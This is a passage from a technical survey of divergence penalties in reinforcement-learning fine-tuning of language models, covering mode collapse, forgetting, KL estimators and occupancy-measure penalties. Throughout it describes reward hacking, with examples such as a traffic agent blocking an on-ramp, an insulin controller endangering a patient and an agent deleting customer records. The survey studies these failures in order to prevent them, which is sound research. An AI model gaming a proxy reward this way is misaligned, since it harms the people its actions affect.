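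Pass@k mixes diversity with accuracy, since a model that is right more often scores higher even if it always gives the same answer. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, separate the two with a benchmark whose checker also identifies which solution a response contains. They measure the probability that two correct responses to the same problem contain different solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, this probability fell in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training method. Strong models can also lack diversity. GPT-5.6 Sol colored graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts across 128 problems, but 95.1% of the pairs of correct answers to the same problem were identical.

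Their remedy is replay, which stores one correct example of each distinct solution found during training and keeps training the model on all of them equally, however often each was found. Replay can therefore preserve only solutions that training has sampled. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, they compared it with KL penalties of various strengths toward the original model. On average over three tasks, replay had a higher pass@8 than a KL penalty that preserved the same diversity. But the KL penalty, which can preserve only the variety the original model has, did better on two of the tasks, Python programs and a planning task about ingredients, because the original model was already varied there.

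### Forgetting

A policy can also lose abilities unrelated to the new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked which measure of change best predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Some models learned by imitating supplied answers and others by GRPO with no KL penalty. At the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept far more of their old abilities.

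To compare possible explanations, they used a much smaller problem. They first trained a three-layer network to recognize both digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. In this second task, any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each measure of change, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting is explained by a quadratic curve.

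| Measure of change | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in the network's weights | 0.34–0.58 |

All the output distances are measured on the *new* task, so developers can track them without knowing which old abilities are at risk. Forward KL predicts forgetting best, but its lead over ordinary KL is small and comes from one toy problem. Its fit was weaker in the language models, at 0.71.

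Two further tests support the idea that the final policy affects forgetting more than the training method does. In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep KL lowest, and a network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. A network trained to imitate the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network forgot roughly as much as that network did. On the science questions, learning from the model's own samples kept KL low, whether or not the method also penalized wrong answers.

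They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL from the starting point. That policy is Dymetman's filtered model, if the model can represent it. The proof treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's outputs for correctness and refitting the policy to what remains. Ordinary gradient steps can produce a different policy, as in the calculation where the odds grew from 9:1 to 80:1. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL on one task should damage another, and they haven't tested the relationship in the largest models.

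The database experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning forgets little. GRPO without a penalty lowered Llama's mathematics results from 60.4% to 52.4%, and adding a KL penalty lowered them further, to 48.5%. The different measures may partly explain the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues used standard benchmarks, while Li, Zhou and colleagues counted problems solved in up to 64 attempts, a measure that also falls when a model loses alternative solutions. The penalized run could still fit the proposed law if its forward KL was larger, and *ARMOR* found that strengthening a KL penalty reduces forward KL much more slowly than it reduces KL.

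## What is compared: next tokens, whole responses or states reached

The running example treats a response as a single choice, but training code handles it as a sequence of tokens, and an agent that acts over many steps also changes its surroundings. Developers can apply the same formula to next-token probabilities, whole responses or the states an agent reaches, and the results can differ greatly.

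### From one token to a thousand

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the reference chooses each one from two equally likely options. The trained policy picks the first option 55% of the time.

| Measure | One token | Sum over tokens | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.0050 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 50 | 0.89 |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 10 | about 21,000 |
| Largest density ratio | 1.1 | – | 2.5 × 10^41 |

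KL is the only one of these measures whose token values add up to the value for the whole response. They add up even when later tokens depend on earlier ones, as long as each term compares the policies after the same preceding text and the terms are averaged over text that the trained policy writes. Chi-squared values compound across tokens, as described earlier. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the sum of its token values is only an upper limit on the value for the response.

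A typical response from the trained policy is about 150 times as likely as it was under the reference, although no single token is more than 1.1 times as likely. In the running example, E makes exploits 100 times as likely. If the exploit is one particular 1,000-token response and training spreads the change evenly across its tokens, each token's probability rises only from 0.9908 to 0.9954, which almost any per-token limit would allow.

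For Wasserstein distances, the answer also depends on the ground metric. If the metric counts the positions at which two responses differ, the distance in the table's example is 50 tokens, which equals the sum of the next-token distances. But suppose the reference always opens with "Sorry", the trained policy opens with "Sure" 1% of the time, and both policies continue in the same way given the same opening. If the two openings lead to replies that differ at all 1,000 positions, the next-token distances add up to 0.01, while the distance between whole responses is 10 tokens.

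### Estimating KL from samples

Training code estimates KL from sampled responses. For a sampled token with density ratio w, the three common estimators are

k1 = log w
k2 = ½ × (log w)²
k3 = 1/w − 1 + log w

If the trained policy can still produce everything the reference can, k1 and k3 both average to the KL divergence over its samples, but k2 generally doesn't. If we treat each group in the running example as a single output, k1 and k3 both average 0.036 for E, while k2 averages 0.106.

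Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, show that it can also vary far more. They used 10,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution to estimate its KL divergence from one five times as wide. The true value was 1.13. In four runs, the standard deviation of k1 stayed close to 0.7, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 27. k3 varied so much because 1/w is enormous for outcomes to which the sampled distribution gives almost no probability.

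### Why a correct value can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, which describes how it changes with the model's parameters. A change in the parameters affects an estimator's average in two ways, by changing its value for each response and by changing how often each response occurs. The full gradient is therefore

average of (gradient of k) + average of (k × gradient of log trained probability)

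PPO usually subtracts β × k from the reward, which gives only the second term. GRPO adds β × k to the loss and differentiates it, which gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling step.

For k1, the missing term supplies the entire KL gradient. The reference's probabilities are fixed, so the gradient of k1 itself is the gradient of the log trained probability, which averages to zero because the probabilities sum to one. Using k1 as a loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, while putting it in the reward gives the right gradient.

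Differentiating k2 gives log w times the gradient of the trained policy's log-probability, which is the same gradient as putting k1 in the reward. So k2 gives the correct gradient of the KL even though it is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

Differentiating k3 gives a coefficient of 1 − 1/w instead of log w. The two are nearly equal when w is close to 1. For an output that has become 100 times as likely, the coefficient is 0.99 instead of 4.6, and it never exceeds 1 however likely the output becomes. For an output that has become 100 times less likely, it is −99 instead of −4.6. This coefficient gives the forward KL gradient mentioned earlier.

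Putting k3 in the reward is worse. A token that has become 100 times rarer than under the reference policy should get a bonus that makes it more common again. Under k1 it gets a bonus of 4.6β, but under k3 it gets a penalty of 94.4β, which makes it even rarer.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems at several penalty strengths.

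| Estimator | Place | Effect of the average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Lowers KL | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Lowers KL but raises forward KL at each token | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Lowers forward KL at each token | Stable |

Liu and colleagues' case for k2 as a loss treats the whole response as one action, so it doesn't cover code that computes k2 separately for each token. Such code counts each token's own divergence but ignores how that token changes the divergence at later tokens. In the earlier example, it would miss that "Sure" leads to text where the policies might disagree. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn that implementations that ignore this sequential structure produce "a partial gradient at best".

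#### What the comparisons measure

Shah and colleagues found that models were more accurate when trained with k1 in the reward than with k3 as a loss, the other stable option. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science with Qwen, and 16% and 4% with Llama. The experiments of Liu and colleagues slightly favour k3 instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.5, and its average score on mathematics benchmarks was 29.6% with k2 as a loss and 31.4% with k3. The score was 41.4% without a penalty and 41.8% with k1 as a loss, as we would expect if the k1 loss has no effect.

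Both teams rewarded answers that a program could check, so the penalty had little reward error to guard against. Weaker penalties also gave better results in Shah's stable runs. These experiments are good evidence about which code trains reliably, but a higher score may simply mean that the penalty restrained the model less.

Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning the model keeps updating while slightly older versions of it generate the responses. Without a correction, k1 and k3 then give the wrong gradient, whether they are placed in the reward or used as a loss. Liu and colleagues recommend weighting each sample by its current probability divided by its probability under the version that generated it, and note that code using an estimator as a loss commonly omits this weight. Uncorrected penalties can still help. In Shah's asynchronous runs on arithmetic puzzles, training became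 unstable without a penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss kept it stable at a β of only 0.005.

### Reasoning recipes that keep, weaken or drop the penalty

Published recipes for training reasoning models differ on whether to keep the reference penalty. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1, keeps it, using k3 as a loss. DAPO, a later method for rewards based on fixed rules, recommends removing it to improve performance. GLM-4.5 and Olmo also omitted it on tasks with such rewards.

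The argument for dropping the penalty is that a program that checks final answers makes fewer mistakes than a learned reward model, while the penalty limits useful learning. The benchmark scores above show how much it can limit learning, although β = 0.5 is a strong penalty.

ProRL is a compromise that uses k2 as a loss and periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the trained model. Liu and colleagues credit this with recovering the lost performance while keeping long training runs stable. But because the reference moves, the penalty works like a trust region and no longer protects against slow drift. If exploits can become ten times as common before each replacement, they can go from 0.01% of responses to 10% in three rounds.

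### The states an agent reaches

An agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state. Its occupancy measure describes how often it is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted by γ as before:

occupancy of (s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over steps t of γ^t × probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to one. The agent's discounted reward per step is the average reward under this distribution, so the earlier bounds also hold for agents if we replace the policies with their occupancy measures.

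Small changes in actions can lead to large changes in occupancy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a system controlling a diabetic patient's insulin. The proxy reward favors spending less on insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

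#### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under familiar behavior. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive value r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in states and actions the reference seldom visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

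One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which the proxy reward is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. The two are correlated under normal driving. But a car trained to optimize average speed learns to stop on the on-ramp and block everyone behind it, because the highway traffic then flows freely.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the reference:

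true gain / s(true) ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain / s(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared))

Here s is each reward's standard deviation under the reference, and chi-squared compares the two occupancy measures. To prove it, shift and scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The difference

scaled proxy − r × scaled true reward

has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the chi-squared section, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared), and rearranging gives the theorem.

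In the running example, the correlation under the reference is 0.80. The theorem guarantees that G gains at least 0.046 in true reward, and its actual gain is 0.100. For E, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.112, and the actual loss is 0.100.

To maximize the lower bound, training should maximize

proxy reward − s(proxy) × √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared

A higher correlation r calls for a weaker penalty, but developers can't observe r because they can't observe the true reward. In the running example, if they estimated r from a sample that contained no exploits, they would get 1, and the recommended penalty would be zero.

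A positive lower bound proves that the policy has improved, but a positive bound isn't always achievable. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. For every r, they also construct a case where maximizing the bound leads to the best possible policy.

#### Why limiting actions isn't enough

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no similar guarantee is possible for a penalty on the average difference between action probabilities. Their proof covers every f-divergence and any increasing function of one.

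Their counterexample has a good state from which an agent can move to a bad state that it can never leave. Suppose γ = 0.99 and, at each step in the good state, the reference moves to the bad state with probability 1% and the new policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their action probabilities there is only 0.004 nats. But the reference spends about half its discounted time in each state, while the new policy spends about two-thirds of its discounted time in the bad one. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the KL divergence falls to 0.0004 nats, but the shift in occupancy is just as large.

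The proxy reverses the two states, scoring the good one −1 and the bad one +1. Adding two states that the proxy scores correctly can give it any correlation with the true reward between 0 and 1. For r = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, the new policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward by 0.033 each. The average action-level KL is 0.0001, so the penalty is negligible unless β is in the hundreds. The occupancy penalty is 0.064, nearly twice the gain in proxy reward, so the change lowers the penalized reward.

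The theorem depends on averaging over steps. The discounted *sum* of the action-level KL in this example is 0.013 nats and stays about the same as γ approaches 1. This sum is always at least the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so a limit on total KL does restrict which states an agent reaches, though, as usual with KL, it restricts rare outcomes only weakly.

#### Training against an occupancy penalty

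Developers can compute a model's action probabilities but not its occupancy measure, which also depends on the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference's. If its training succeeds completely, its output is the logarithm of the density ratio. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating the discriminator and running PPO on the adjusted reward

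proxy reward − (penalty strength / √chi-squared) × e^(discriminator output)

The exponential can become extremely large, so they clip this adjustment and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. This keeps training stable but cuts off the largest ratios, which carry the largest penalty in the theorem. Changing the clipping limit tenfold in either direction made little difference to the results.

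The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds at each method's best penalty strength. The occupancy rows compare both states and actions.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Grid world | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
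| Action-level chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

In glucose control, action-level penalties prevented disastrous results but did not improve on the reference. Occupancy penalties improved on it substantially, coming close to the −43.4 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. Nearly all of that gain came from comparing occupancies, since KL and chi-squared occupancy penalties gave similar results. The choice of divergence mattered much only in the grid world.

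These are best-case results, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty strength. Results can be sensitive to that choice. In the pandemic task, halving the best strength for occupancy chi-squared lowered the true reward from −11.17 to −27.16, far below the reference policy's.

For RLHF, the gap between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL seeds. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the median win rate against the reference was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL, but one of the five KL runs fell to 11.9%. The labels are also misleading. By the gradient argument above, the loss used for KL in the RLHF code, k3, lowers forward KL, and the loss used for chi-squared, w + 1/w − 2, lowers forward KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary KL.

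### The exact worst case over correlated rewards

The theorem gives a valid lower bound but not the highest possible one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a given mean and standard deviation under the reference. They solve for the lowest average reward that any of these could give a policy. If P is the policy's proxy gain divided by s(proxy), then

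worst true gain / s(true) = r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − P²)

This bound differs from the earlier one by the P² under the square root. We can split the change in the policy into a part that follows the proxy, whose size is P, and a remainder, whose size is √(chi-squared − P²). The correlation determines the first part's effect on the true reward, so only the remainder can do unexpected harm. If the density ratio rises linearly with the proxy reward, there is no remainder and the worst case is r × P. The optimal policy under an ordinary chi-squared penalty has this linear form until some outputs reach zero probability.

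For G, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.046 to 0.060. For E, the formula gives a loss of 0.100, which equals the actual loss, so no true reward with the same correlation could make E's loss larger.

The result covers only states and actions that the reference visits. Elsewhere the correlation places no restriction on the true reward, so the worst case is unlimited. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained with ORPO still visited states and actions that the reference does not, because ORPO's discriminator received too few updates to learn the very large density ratios that should, in theory, keep the policy away. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and raised ORPO's worst-case reward. Their error bound for the estimated ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

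Another version restricts rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and headway in traffic. This rules out implausible true rewards, and the worst-case weights show developers which features a policy neglects. The restriction helps only if the list of features is right. When the evaluation included features that were absent from training, this version's advantage shrank, while the general version lost very little.

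In tests on the same five tasks, the general method had the highest worst-case reward and remained competitive with ORPO on the true reward. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, the researchers also sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their methods had higher and steadier average rewards than ORPO over most of the range. This is reasonable evidence of robustness to an unknown true reward, but the test favors methods trained for that purpose. It also excluded trajectories that entered states the reference never visited, where the guarantee fails. The researchers reported those separately. They chose r by worst-case reward, which is practical because developers can estimate it without access to the true reward.

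### Language-model agents that use tools

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Both policies receive the same prompts, so every f-divergence between their occupancy measures equals the average divergence between their response distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if we instead treat each token as an action, the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the token KLs. They expect occupancy and action divergences to differ once developers train agents over long conversations or with tools.

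Whether the occupancy KL differs from the discounted sum of the token KLs depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools have returned, the two are equal. Given the same transcript, a tool's next output has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels out of the density ratio. Developers can then measure the occupancy KL without a discriminator.

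Per-token KL needs to be added up over the whole episode. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens with an average KL of 0.0002 nats per token has a total KL of 10 nats, which was enough to make the teaching much worse in the experiment with the silent teacher.

The state could instead be the outside world, such as the contents of a company's database. Two agents that leave the database in the same condition then count as identical, even if they used different commands. This permits harmless changes in wording and method that a transcript-level penalty would discourage. But nobody can compute the probabilities of these states, so a discriminator has to learn them from samples.

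Rare disasters are the hardest case for a discriminator. Suppose the reference deletes customer records once in 10,000 tasks and the trained agent does so once in 100. A batch of 200 tasks from each would contain about two deletions by the trained agent and almost certainly none by the reference. The discriminator could learn to associate deletions with the trained agent, but it couldn't distinguish a density ratio of 100 from one of 10,000. If its description of the database didn't include whether the records still existed, it would learn nothing about deletions.

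Neither team tested an agent of this kind. Their control tasks used small networks and simulators with compact states, and their language-model experiments involved single responses.
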